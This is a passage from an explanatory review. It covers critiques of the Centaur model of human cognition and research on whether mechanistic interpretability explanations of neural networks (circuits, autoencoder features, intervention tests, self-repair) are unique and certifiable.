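Orr and colleagues think even the modest version is mistaken, because a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms and Centaur proposes none. In their view, it therefore leads towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Existing theories of the mind rule out some results. No existing theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, for example, but a network trained in the same way as Centaur could probably learn to predict such results if given them. If Centaur's predictions had been poor, nobody would have known which idea about the mind to give up, since the fault could have been in the training data, the architecture or any of the 70 billion parameters.

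Binz and colleagues found that, in a set of economic games, Centaur predicted human choices with 64% accuracy and an artificial agent's with 35%. This difference reflects what Centaur learned from human data, so it doesn't show that the method would have failed on data no human could produce, which is Orr and colleagues' concern.

They are also unconvinced by the brain scans. A person's brain and Centaur both have to register the same features of a task, so one can help predict the other even if they process those features differently.

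In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind. In O'Grady's 2025 news story for *Science*, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, Bowers reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and that his team could prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond. In both cases, Centaur fails to predict human behaviour as well as to explain it.

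In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like behaviour the "ascription fallacy". They tried to show that the behaviour is easy to match by giving five general-purpose language models a file about the two-step task, without training them on human choices. The models scored 0.54 to 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51.

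This experiment is weak because the file listed which aliens would hand over treasure in the current round, information the human participants did not have. When the team removed it, the two models for which they report results scored 0.669 and 0.688, hardly better than guessing. The fallacy remains, but the experiment does not show that ordinary language models predict people as well as Centaur does.

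Da Pelo and colleagues also gave Centaur a score of 0.42 out of 1 for "cognitive plausibility". It scored 0.96 for matching human performance but only 0.17 for structure, which counts for half the total. For structure, they checked four features that theories of learning attribute to people doing the two-step task, such as updating the value of an option after each reward. Centaur had one of the four. This check is more informative than another measure of fit, but it compares Centaur with current theories of the mind, which may be wrong.

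### Changing the prompt

Other critics altered Centaur's input to find out what its predictions depend on. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat the cognitive models even when the prompt described no task. They concluded that much of its advantage comes from patterns in a person's sequence of choices, such as a tendency to repeat the previous choice.

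Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best:

- **No instructions.** They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the person saw and did. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- **Misleading instructions.** They replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur went on predicting the real choices, and again beat the cognitive models on all four.
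- **Choices only.** They deleted everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions. The misleading instruction is poor evidence for this, because Centaur is meant to predict a person's choices, and the prompt still contained the record of a person who had not followed that instruction. The choices-only result is more troubling, since the whole description of the task had been removed. But Centaur did significantly better with the original prompt than with any of the altered ones, so it must use some of the prompt besides the choices.

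Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, tested this on smaller networks trained on the same data. They kept the layout of the prompt and the person's choices, but replaced the details of what the person saw and what happened next with generic placeholders. By their measure, this removed 75.7% of what the networks had learned, and it pushed performance below chance. These networks, at least, therefore can't be relying on choice history alone. But the figure may exaggerate how much they rely on the details. A network that only lacked information should be able to do as well as chance, so part of the drop probably occurred because the new prompts were unfamiliar.

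Showing that a network uses the right information addresses the worry that it relies on shortcuts, but the network could still process that information in a way that no person does.

### Predicting a choice and producing behaviour

A network can predict a person's next choice well without behaving like a person. Suppose someone makes 100 choices between two slot machines and switches once, when the better machine changes. A rule that repeats the previous choice correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but it never switches when it plays the game by itself.

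Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur by feeding its own choices back into the prompt. In a game where the better option changed halfway through, Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama predicted individual choices less well but adapted more like the learning model the team used as its standard.

They also used the horizon task, in which people explore more when they have more choices left in which to use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same task, with Centaur earning an average reward of 54.1, compared with 52.8 for people, and exploring to a similar degree. The two teams measured different things. Centaur could match people's average reward with a different pattern of choices, so the pattern is the better test of whether it explores as people do.

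### A yardstick and a source of hypotheses

Binz and colleagues do not seem to have published a point-by-point answer to these criticisms. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026) reports that they had not responded to its questions about Liu and Ding's study by publication. But they had already proposed uses for Centaur that don't require it to think like a person.

One is as a yardstick. If Centaur can predict a choice that a theory gets wrong, the choice was predictable and the theory is missing something. Binz and colleagues tried this on an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more trustworthy than others. They proceeded as follows:

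1. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties.
2. They turned this into a formal model. Its score on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur.
3. They looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the model did not. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it.
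4. They let the model weigh both considerations at once instead of using the best expert only for ties. The score fell to 71.7.

The result is a simple, readable model that fits as well as Centaur, but it is still only a how-possibly explanation of how people combine the ratings.

A network used to estimate how predictable people are also has to be accurate on the experiments it is applied to. Eight of Oh and Gobet's networks had nearly identical scores on familiar experiments, from 0.509 to 0.537, but their scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 on 18 new ones. Oh and Gobet therefore trust such estimates only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. They also state that the networks are not theories of cognition.

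The other use is to generate hypotheses. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a reply to the critics. The team includes several of Centaur's creators and Strittmatter, who had worked with Namazova on the critical study. They accept that Centaur differs from people in places, but argue that it can still help researchers choose between theories as long as it correctly predicts the behaviour on which the theories disagree.

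To test this, they had AI agents design experiments about choosing between two products, run them on Centaur, and rewrite whichever of two competing theories did worse. After 25 rounds, they tested the final theories on ten experiments with real people. The final theories had errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two starting theories.

This is evidence that a theory developed on Centaur can apply to people, and it comes from the kind of outside test that Oh and Jin ask for. The starting theories were easy to improve on, though, because both ignored how much better one product was on any given feature. Jagadish and colleagues also stayed close to Centaur's training data, and they warn that the agents could not have detected a theory that was true of Centaur but not of people, which only the human experiments could do.

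The human experiments don't settle how people choose either. In the best theory developed using Centaur, a large enough difference on one important feature can end the search, and people otherwise add up the evidence. The theories that the same procedure had developed using human participants are variants of adding up weighted evidence. Their error was 0.018, about the same as the Centaur theory's given the uncertainty. Choosing between these accounts would require an experiment for which their predictions differ.

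## Several explanations can fit one network

For a very small neural network, researchers can list the candidate explanations and count how many fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that enough evidence would rule out all but one. In their main example, tens of thousands of explanations passed the kind of test that researchers in this field normally use.

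### Two circuits, one truth table

One example is exclusive or (XOR), which takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Engineers can build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways. One circuit checks whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether the inputs are not both 1 (NAND), and gives 1 if both conditions are true. Another checks whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and gives 1 if either condition is true.

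| A | B | OR | NAND | Both checks succeed | A without B | B without A | Either found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The answers, in bold, are identical, but the intermediate steps differ, so someone who could see those steps could tell which circuit was running.

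In a neural network, however, the steps are numbers without labels, and a researcher has to decide which numbers count as "true". For example, a network might have two neurons between input and output. Neuron 1 computes A + B. Neuron 2 computes A + B − 1, or gives 0 if that is negative. The output is neuron 1 minus twice neuron 2.

| A | B | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
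| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two readings fit every row. In the first, neuron 1 is OR, with both 1 and 2 counting as true, and neuron 2 is AND, so the output is "OR but not AND". In the second, neuron 1 is XOR, with 1 counting as true and both 0 and 2 as false, and the output copies it.

An intervention can distinguish these explanations. When A and B are both 1, neuron 1 is at 2, and overwriting neuron 2 with 0 changes the output to 2. If any output above one half counts as true, the "OR but not AND" reading predicts this result correctly, but the copying reading does not. Interventions can therefore eliminate explanations that fit all the ordinary data. Méloux and colleagues asked whether interventions eliminate all but one explanation.

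### Counting the explanations

This kind of explanation has two parts, an algorithm and the places in the network where its steps happen. Researchers can start with either.

In their study of the indirect-object task, Wang and colleagues first looked for a circuit and then worked out what its heads do. Méloux and colleagues followed the same order with a network that had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. They went through the possible circuits and kept those that always gave the same answer as the whole network. They then tried to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Applying a neuron's gate to the values read from earlier neurons had to give the value read from that neuron. Both readings of the two-neuron example pass this test.

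Starting from the algorithm means choosing one in advance and searching for neurons that could carry out its steps. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, the XOR circuits described above. To test a proposed location, they replaced the neurons' activations with those from a different input, made the matching change in the algorithm, and compared the outputs. The share of cases in which the outputs agree is called interchange intervention accuracy, and they accepted only explanations with a perfect score.

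| Starting point | What they counted | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Circuits with zero error | 85 |
| Place | Consistent interpretations of each circuit, on average | about 536 |
| Algorithm | Ways to locate either of the two algorithms in the network | 159 |

Multiplying 85 by 536 gives about 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons. Consistency is a fairly weak test, as the copying reading shows, so some of these might fail an intervention. The 159 explanations are arguably more worrying because they had already passed an intervention. They came from only two algorithms, each of which fitted perfectly in more than one place.

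Méloux and colleagues report that making the network larger, training it for longer, adding noise or training it on several tasks at once did not solve the problem. They found 3,209 circuits in a network trained on images of handwritten digits.

Later experiments looked for conditions that make a circuit unique. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, presented at a 2026 conference, describes small networks trained on Boolean tasks like XOR. Methods that push a network to use fewer connections were only weakly related to uniqueness, and wider layers gave significantly more equivalent circuits. Task difficulty strongly predicted uniqueness, with simpler tasks producing more redundant circuits. XOR in a network with neurons to spare is therefore close to a worst case, and its circuit counts are a poor guide to how many explanations a harder task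 would allow. But language models have very wide layers, so there is no reason to assume they avoid the problem.

### Rival circuits in a language model

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can search for different circuits that perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. Two of the circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, about as many as expected by chance. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit picked the right name every time. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

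This is strong evidence that high accuracy does not single out one circuit, but weaker evidence that GPT-2 small has 20 ways of finding "Mary", because a circuit run on its own may do something that it never does inside the full network.

One of the team's own circuits may get the right answer by a method that the whole network does not use. It has just three connections and picks the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs through head 7 of layer 10, one of the negative name movers, which normally lower the score of the right answer. In this circuit, the inputs that normally determine how much weight the head gives each word are all zero, so it probably weights every word about equally. It would then lower the score of "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" ahead.

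Chen and colleagues object to calling any one of the circuits they found *the* mechanism, but they still regard the circuits as meaningful because removing one reduces the network's accuracy to roughly chance.

### One mechanism or many?

Circuits that look different may also be parts of the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) on five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model was given a sequence of random words, followed by the beginning of the same sequence, and had to predict the next word. The team ran a standard search algorithm on sequences of rare words, common words and words in between, three times for each condition, and got 75 circuits.

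The circuits differed from one another, even when the team repeated the search with words of the same frequency. In the largest network, two such circuits had on average 38% of their combined connections in common. It would have been easy to conclude that the networks process rare and common words differently, but three results point the other way:

- Connections that the search had selected for only one group of words helped with the other groups almost as much. The benefit elsewhere was 81% to 97% of the benefit for the original group.
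- In the four larger networks, the connections that most groups shared were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
- Internal states from one group of words could stand in for those from another.

A test that never finds a difference would give the same results, so Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. By disabling components, they confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts of the network, and their tests detected the difference.

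In this case, the search algorithm was probably selecting among many equally good subsets of one mechanism, so a new circuit does not necessarily mean a new mechanism. But this result does not refute the other findings. The Pythia circuits had a large shared core, which the GPT-2 circuits lack, and a single mechanism seems likely for a simple copying task anyway. Makou and colleagues also did not test for differences between word positions or between features within a component.

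Similar evidence comes from individual neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. In three language models with between one and two billion parameters, Yavuz picked 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question whose answer is Simba. The models then usually scored "Simba" above "Scar". Doing the same to 12 random neurons never had this effect.

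Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of twelve neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the network's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the network's confidence in its original answer was low, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for low confidence after seeing some of the results.

The effects of the neurons roughly added up, so each of these subsets may have pushed the same total past the point where the answer changes, and they need not be rival mechanisms. But a researcher who had found only one subset and called it the network's "Simba" circuit would have been wrong to suggest that those neurons were special.

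Explanations can also be reconciled if they describe the network at different levels. "It computes XOR" and "it computes OR but not AND" are both true of the two-neuron network, and the second gives more detail. Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases by comparing only explanations that cover the same behaviour and assign logic gates to neurons. Some of these explanations may still be more compatible than they look, because one neuron can carry several signals. Neuron 1 in the example shows whether OR is true, and a value of 2 shows that AND is true as well.

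Choosing the level of detail for an explanation is also difficult. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components such as attention heads and perceptrons are consistent but overlap heavily between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but inconsistent.

### Features that depend on the method

Many researchers hope to avoid both problems by using better units. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, and a circuit made of features is easier to interpret than one of heads or neurons.

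If these features were the network's real units, a longer list should contain everything in a shorter one, plus whatever the shorter one missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared lists of different lengths for GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder, 657 (43%) had no close match in another with 768. Adding these features to the smaller autoencoder generally made its reconstructions more accurate, so the smaller autoencoder had been missing information.

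The longer lists also merged concepts, so they were not simply more complete. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A short list might have six features, one for each colour and shape, so describing a blue square would take two. A longer list might have nine, one for each combination, so it would take only one. Autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time, which favours a single "blue square" feature even if the network itself keeps blue and square separate. Leask and colleagues broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, fame and Germany, among others. They recommend trying lists of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

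Autoencoders of the same size can also learn different features. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features matched between autoencoders of equal size, but Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half reappear when training starts from different random numbers. As *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, a method that gives different features on each run cannot reliably recover the true ones. Finding the same features every time would not prove that they are real, since a method can repeat the same mistake.

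*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that individual features change from run to run, while the larger regions of activation space they jointly cover are reproducible. Runs that produce different features may therefore still cover the same regions, in which case researchers should have more confidence in the regions than in the individual features.

### When two networks share an explanation

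Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, set aside the search for the right explanation and try to establish whether two networks have the same one. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test works like this:

1. Make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its way of doing the task unchanged.
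2. Measure how easily a linear formula can convert the activations of one network into those of another.
3. Check whether each original network is closer to its own variants than to the other original.

The score is near 1 if the two networks share an interpretation, because each should then be at least as close to the other as to its own variants. The score is 0 if each network's own variants are always closer.

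Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its members. They built 100 networks for each algorithm. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. So the test can distinguish networks that behave almost identically, and the score reflects how similar their algorithms are.

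On the indirect-object task, the averages were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in GPT-2 small and medium and a different one in the Pythia models. But the families were also trained on different data, which could make their activations differ even if the algorithm were the same. The test also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit, so any uncertainty about the circuit makes the result uncertain too.

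Sun and Toneva prove that similar activations imply similar interpretations, but the guarantee is weaker for more abstract interpretations, because more networks of very different kinds count as implementing them. Even a perfect score would show only that two networks share an explanation, not what it is. Networks that perform equally well may not share an explanation. In *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), 30 networks had perfect accuracy on one task, but their smallest circuits ranged from two to four units.

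### Does it matter?

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation to predict or control a network, but do need one to understand it. This is broadly right, although some kinds of prediction and control also need a unique explanation.

Any explanation that passes the benchmark can be used to predict outputs on familiar kinds of input, because all passing explanations give the same answers there. On unfamiliar inputs, their predictions may differ. A researcher who finds several passing explanations, rather than stopping at the first, can compare their predictions and be more confident where they match.

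Producing an effect in a network does not require a unique explanation of how the network works. Anyone who wants the answer "Simba" can use whichever neurons produce it, after testing them on the questions that matter. Guaranteeing that a network will *not* do something is much harder, because disabling one circuit may leave another that does the same job, as Wang and colleagues discovered when the backup name movers took over. For the same reason, a monitor that checks one circuit for signs of dangerous behaviour could miss it if the network can also produce it in another way.

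If incompatible explanations of a network pass the same tests, researchers can't claim that any one of them describes how the network actually works. Each is then a how-possibly explanation, an account of how the network could work. Researchers can still assert whatever the passing explanations have in common, and harder tests can increase that overlap. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, the circuits only had to choose the right name, and all of them shared 35 of the 644 connections that appeared in at least one circuit. When the circuits had to match the network's probabilities for every possible next word, they shared 226 of 787.

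## What intervention experiments can establish

Researchers can record and change a neural network's internal steps as well as observe its outputs. In the XOR network, overwriting one neuron ruled out an explanation that had fitted every input and output. But Méloux and colleagues found that interventions can leave more than one explanation consistent with the results, and researchers can run only a limited number of interventions. It is therefore useful to know which claims about a mechanism an experiment can settle and how many trials that takes.

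### Four claims about a component

Before asking whether a component matters, what it does and how it depends on others, Hu and colleagues ask whether it carries the relevant information at all. The S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small illustrate the four claims:

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | The heads' output reveals which name occurred twice | Someone can predict the name from the output |
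| The network uses it | The prediction depends on that output | Changing the output changes the prediction |
| The component has a certain role | The heads lower the weight that name movers give to "John" | Interventions for which rival accounts of the role predict different results |
| The components are organised in a certain way | The name movers depend on these heads, which depend on the duplicate-token heads | Interventions on several components, with measurements of the steps in between |

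Evidence for the first claim is easy to get and proves little. Hu and colleagues cite research in which activity in many visual areas of the brain revealed what kind of object a person was looking at, but activity in only some of those areas predicted how the person would categorise it. Language models also encode grammatical properties that their task does not require.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims in a similar way, using a "ladder" from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is correlation, the next is the average effect of an intervention, and the highest is what would have happened on one occasion if something had been different. They classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. Typically, researchers show that changing some heads changes the behaviour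 and then call those heads "the" circuit, although other heads might have qualified equally well. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues accept that some authors may use them out of convention.

### The price of a claim

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, Diaoxuan He, Linqian Wu and colleagues calculate the minimum number of trials needed to establish a claim about a mechanism.

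Suppose researchers copy the activity of a few components from a network's run on one prompt into its run on another, and count a success when the network then gives the first prompt's answer. They claim this works more than 90% of the time. The true rate is 94%, so they are correct. But they see only the successes and failures, and a network with a true rate of 90% could produce the same results by chance.

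Each trial helps to tell the two apart. A success is 0.94/0.90 = 1.04 times as likely if the rate is 94%, and a failure is 0.06/0.10 = 0.6 times as likely. Multiplying these ratios over all the trials gives the total evidence. It is simpler to add their logarithms, and the average gain per trial is

0.94 × ln(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.01.

This is the information distance, D\*, from the true mechanism to the nearest one that would make the claim false. The general definition allows for a choice of experiments:

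D\* = max over w, min over θ′, of Σ wₐ × KL(Pₐ, P′ₐ).

Here wₐ is the share of trials used for experiment a, Pₐ gives the probabilities of its results under the true mechanism, and P′ₐ gives them under a mechanism θ′ that makes the claim false. KL is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two, as in the example. The experimenter divides the trials among the experiments in the most informative way, and θ′ is the mechanism that is hardest to rule out among those that make the claim false.

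To keep the probability of asserting a false claim below α, the evidence has to reach a ratio of about 1/α. Since each trial adds D\* on average, an experiment needs on average at least

log(1/α)/D\* trials.

With α = 0.05 and D\* = 0.01, the lower bound on the average number of trials is 3.0/0.01, or about 300. A single experiment can finish sooner by chance.

If D\* = 0, the experiments cannot separate the true mechanism from mechanisms that make the claim false, and no number of trials is enough. A valid procedure will then assert the claim with probability at most α, even if the claim is true. For the two liver enzymes with the same Km, D\* is zero for blood tests at any dose, and rises above zero once someone blocks one of the enzymes.

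The team also designed a procedure for testing claims, which it calls a certificate. In one small network, the team used it to test whether any of 42 sets of neurons had a success rate above 90%:

| True rate of the best set | D\* | Minimum average number of trials | Median number the team needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 0.010 | 293 | 1,280 |
| 92% | 0.0024 | 1,260 | 5,810 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,230 | 22,500 |
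| 90.5% | 0.00014 | 21,200 | 83,700 |

Halving the gap between the true rate and the threshold means the claim needs about four times as much testing. The certificate requires more testing than the minimum partly because the experimenter does not know in advance which set is the good one.

### Twin networks

Two networks can have an information distance of zero and still work very differently. He, Wu and colleagues built such a pair, each with four units that are on or off.

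In the first network, each unit takes input from the other three and turns on if an odd number of them are on. The units follow this rule correctly between 78% and 85% of the time. In the second, the units form a chain, and each correctly copies the one before it 69.7% of the time. The experimenter sets one unit as the input and reads an output two steps later.

In the chain, the output matches the input if both copies are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.697² + 0.303² = 57.8%. In the first network, the starting states of the other units cancel out over two steps, and the output also matches the input 57.8% of the time. This holds for all 16 starting states, so an experimenter who only compares inputs with outputs cannot tell the networks apart.

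Recording one unit at the intermediate step takes about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1, while recording all four units takes about four trials.

The twins match only at a delay of two steps, so a behavioural experimenter could also have told them apart by reading the output one step earlier. But the team proves that for any network of this type, and any delay, some chain-like network without feedback behaves identically at that delay.

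Access to some of the internal units may not be enough either. In a related network with five units, two of them hidden, the recordings depend only on the product of two numbers that measure how reliable the hidden units are, so longer recordings cannot separate the two numbers. Setting one hidden unit once provides the missing information.

### Equally accurate, differently built

The team looked for the same effect in trained networks. It trained 30 networks, each with six hidden neurons, to read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 were 100% accurate. The team then stopped each network partway through a string, replaced the values of some neurons with their values from another string, and let the network continue. A set of neurons passed if, more than 90% of the time, the network continued as though it had read the other string. The smallest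 set that passed had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

The team ran a similar test on the indirect-object task with GPT-2 small and five models of the same design, which other researchers had trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. The team used prompts that differed only in the repeated name and swapped the output of attention heads at the final word. Passing 90% took three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models. All six were at least 98.9% accurate on the task.

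No pair of heads in GPT-2 small succeeded more than 46.6% of the time, while exactly one pair passed in each of the other networks. This need not conflict with the 20 circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for the same task, because the tests were different. Chen and colleagues ran each circuit with every other connection set to zero, whereas He, Wu and colleagues left the rest of the network working, so a circuit can be the only one to pass one test and one of many to pass the other.

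The size of a circuit also depends on the threshold. The best pairs in the five networks have success rates from 90.5% to 97.5%, so at a threshold of 95%, three of the networks still need two heads and the other two need three. In one of the five, the best pair's rate varied between 93.7% and 96.3% over the second half of training, so at the 95% threshold its circuit grew from two heads to three and shrank again, while the network's accuracy hardly changed. The contrast between GPT-2 small and the other five at 90% is more convincing, because GPT-2 small's best pair is so far below that threshold.

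### Reading a claim off a batch of prompts

Researchers usually test a circuit on a batch of prompts and report the score. He, Wu and colleagues measured how often this leads to a false claim. They set the passing threshold half a percentage point above the success rate of the best set of heads, which made the claim "some set of this size passes" false. They then tested every candidate set on the same prompts. At least one set appeared to pass 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

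Chance explains this, because a success rate near 90% typically varies by about three percentage points with 100 prompts. A half-point gap is too small to detect at that sample size, and even with 2,000 prompts the rate still varies by about 0.7 points. Testing hundreds of sets and reporting the best also favours sets that scored well by luck. The certificate produced no false claims in 3,600 trials of this kind.

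When a score is reported on its own, the reader cannot tell how far it could be from the truth. This is a more serious problem than a claim being wrong by half a point, which would rarely mislead anyone about a network.

### Certifying claims about larger networks

The team then tested its certificates on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, from the Qwen, SmolLM and Granite families. The tasks were indirect objects, capital cities and multiple-choice questions, in 16 combinations of network and task. For each combination, the team proceeded as follows:

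1. It searched for small sets of heads that seemed to carry the answer.
2. It estimated each set's success rate on fresh prompts.
3. It registered claims of the form "at most k heads suffice", with a threshold and a predicted number of trials.
4. It tested each claim on new prompts until the evidence was strong enough or the budget ran out.
5. It checked the successful sets on another sample.

The team certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 trials for each, and all 220 passed the final check. The number of trials fell within the predicted range for 89% of them, slightly above the 80% target. The other three claims remained unsettled even after 200,000 trials each. All three involved the smallest network and a 98% threshold, and their best sets had success rates of about 98.0% to 98.1%.

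Researchers can confirm such a claim about a circuit with a known risk of error, and can estimate beforehand how much testing that will take. This doesn't mean that 99% of claims about circuits are true. The team registered a claim only if the estimated rate was at least 0.2 percentage points above the threshold, so most of the claims were probably true before testing began.

One working set proves that k heads are enough, but proving that no smaller set is enough takes far more trials because every smaller set has to fail. Ruling out every single head in a network took about 700 to 2,600 trials, and ruling out every pair took 110,000 to 330,000. The experiments established the exact size in six of the 16 combinations. Recalling a capital city takes exactly two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and exactly three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions, although all three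 models answer almost perfectly.

These are real but narrow results about mechanisms. The three heads that suffice in GPT-2 small are all S-inhibition heads. Swapping them changes the signal that the name movers receive, which the name movers then process as usual. The three heads are therefore only part of the mechanism, which also includes the name movers that write the answer.

In terms of Hu and colleagues' distinctions, the certificate shows that the network uses the information these heads carry at the last word. It does not establish what each head does or how the heads depend on one another. It also applies only to prompts from the same templates, and success means only that the network ranked one answer above one alternative. One of the SmolLM models ranked the right letter above the alternative on 98.3% of the multiple-choice prompts, but the right letter was its most likely next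 word on only 7% of them.

The definition of D\* allows researchers to certify a claim about a role, but they would first have to describe the mechanisms that would make the claim false and find an experiment that would give different results under those mechanisms than under the claimed one. For "at most three heads suffice", they only need to count successes, but for "this head lowers the weight given to the repeated name", they have to list the other things the head might be doing.

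### Self-repair

Removing a component and measuring the damage can understate how much the component matters, because the rest of the network often compensates for part of the loss. Wang and colleagues first saw this in 2022, when the backup name movers took over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, then found that when they disabled one attention layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that this also happens with single heads, on ordinary text and in several families of language model.

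Rushing and Nanda compare a head's direct effect with the drop in the right word's score when the experimenter replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text. The direct effect is how much the head's own output adds to that score. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5 but the score drops by only 0.2. Later components have made up the other 0.3, which is the self-repair. An experimenter who measured only the drop would underestimate the head's direct effect by more than half.

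Both numbers are correct. The head contributes 0.5 if everything after it is held fixed and 0.2 if later components can change in response. Joshi and colleagues point out more generally that a claim about what would have happened without a component has to specify what is held fixed. By reusing a prompt, researchers can repeat an experiment on a network exactly, which is impossible with a patient, but they still have to choose what to hold fixed.

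Self-repair is too irregular for a simple correction. Rushing and Nanda found that it varied greatly from word to word, and that later components sometimes overcompensated, so the network did better without the head. Self-repair can also happen without a backup. Before predicting a word, the network rescales its list of numbers to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the numbers smaller, so the rescaling enlarges the remaining ones. This may account for about 30% of the effect. Some of the rest comes from neurons that normally counteract the head and stop when it is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) develops this second idea by treating the usual ways of removing a component as different doses of the same treatment.

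Interventions in biology can also make a brain region seem more important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which temporarily silencing a brain region immediately stopped the birds singing, while permanently destroying it disrupted their song only for a time. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so the immediate effect was larger than that region's own contribution to singing.

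One remedy is to disturb several parts together and compare the results. While mice wait to make a movement, activity in both halves of the brain predicts what they will do. This activity quickly recovered when experimenters briefly silenced one half, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the wait ended. Either half can therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on one half alone could have shown.

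*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to GPT-2 small. When researchers remove heads one at a time and rank them by the damage, a known backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. When they first remove the three main name movers, the figure rises to 94%. To find the backups, an experimenter had to suspect that something was compensating.

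### The patching illusion

Self-repair can hide a component's importance. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes the reverse error, in which an intervention produces the expected answer through a route that the network does not normally use.

The error can occur when researchers change a weighted combination of neurons, called a direction, instead of a whole component. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input to its output through three hidden units. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, and unit 1 does not affect it.

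| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
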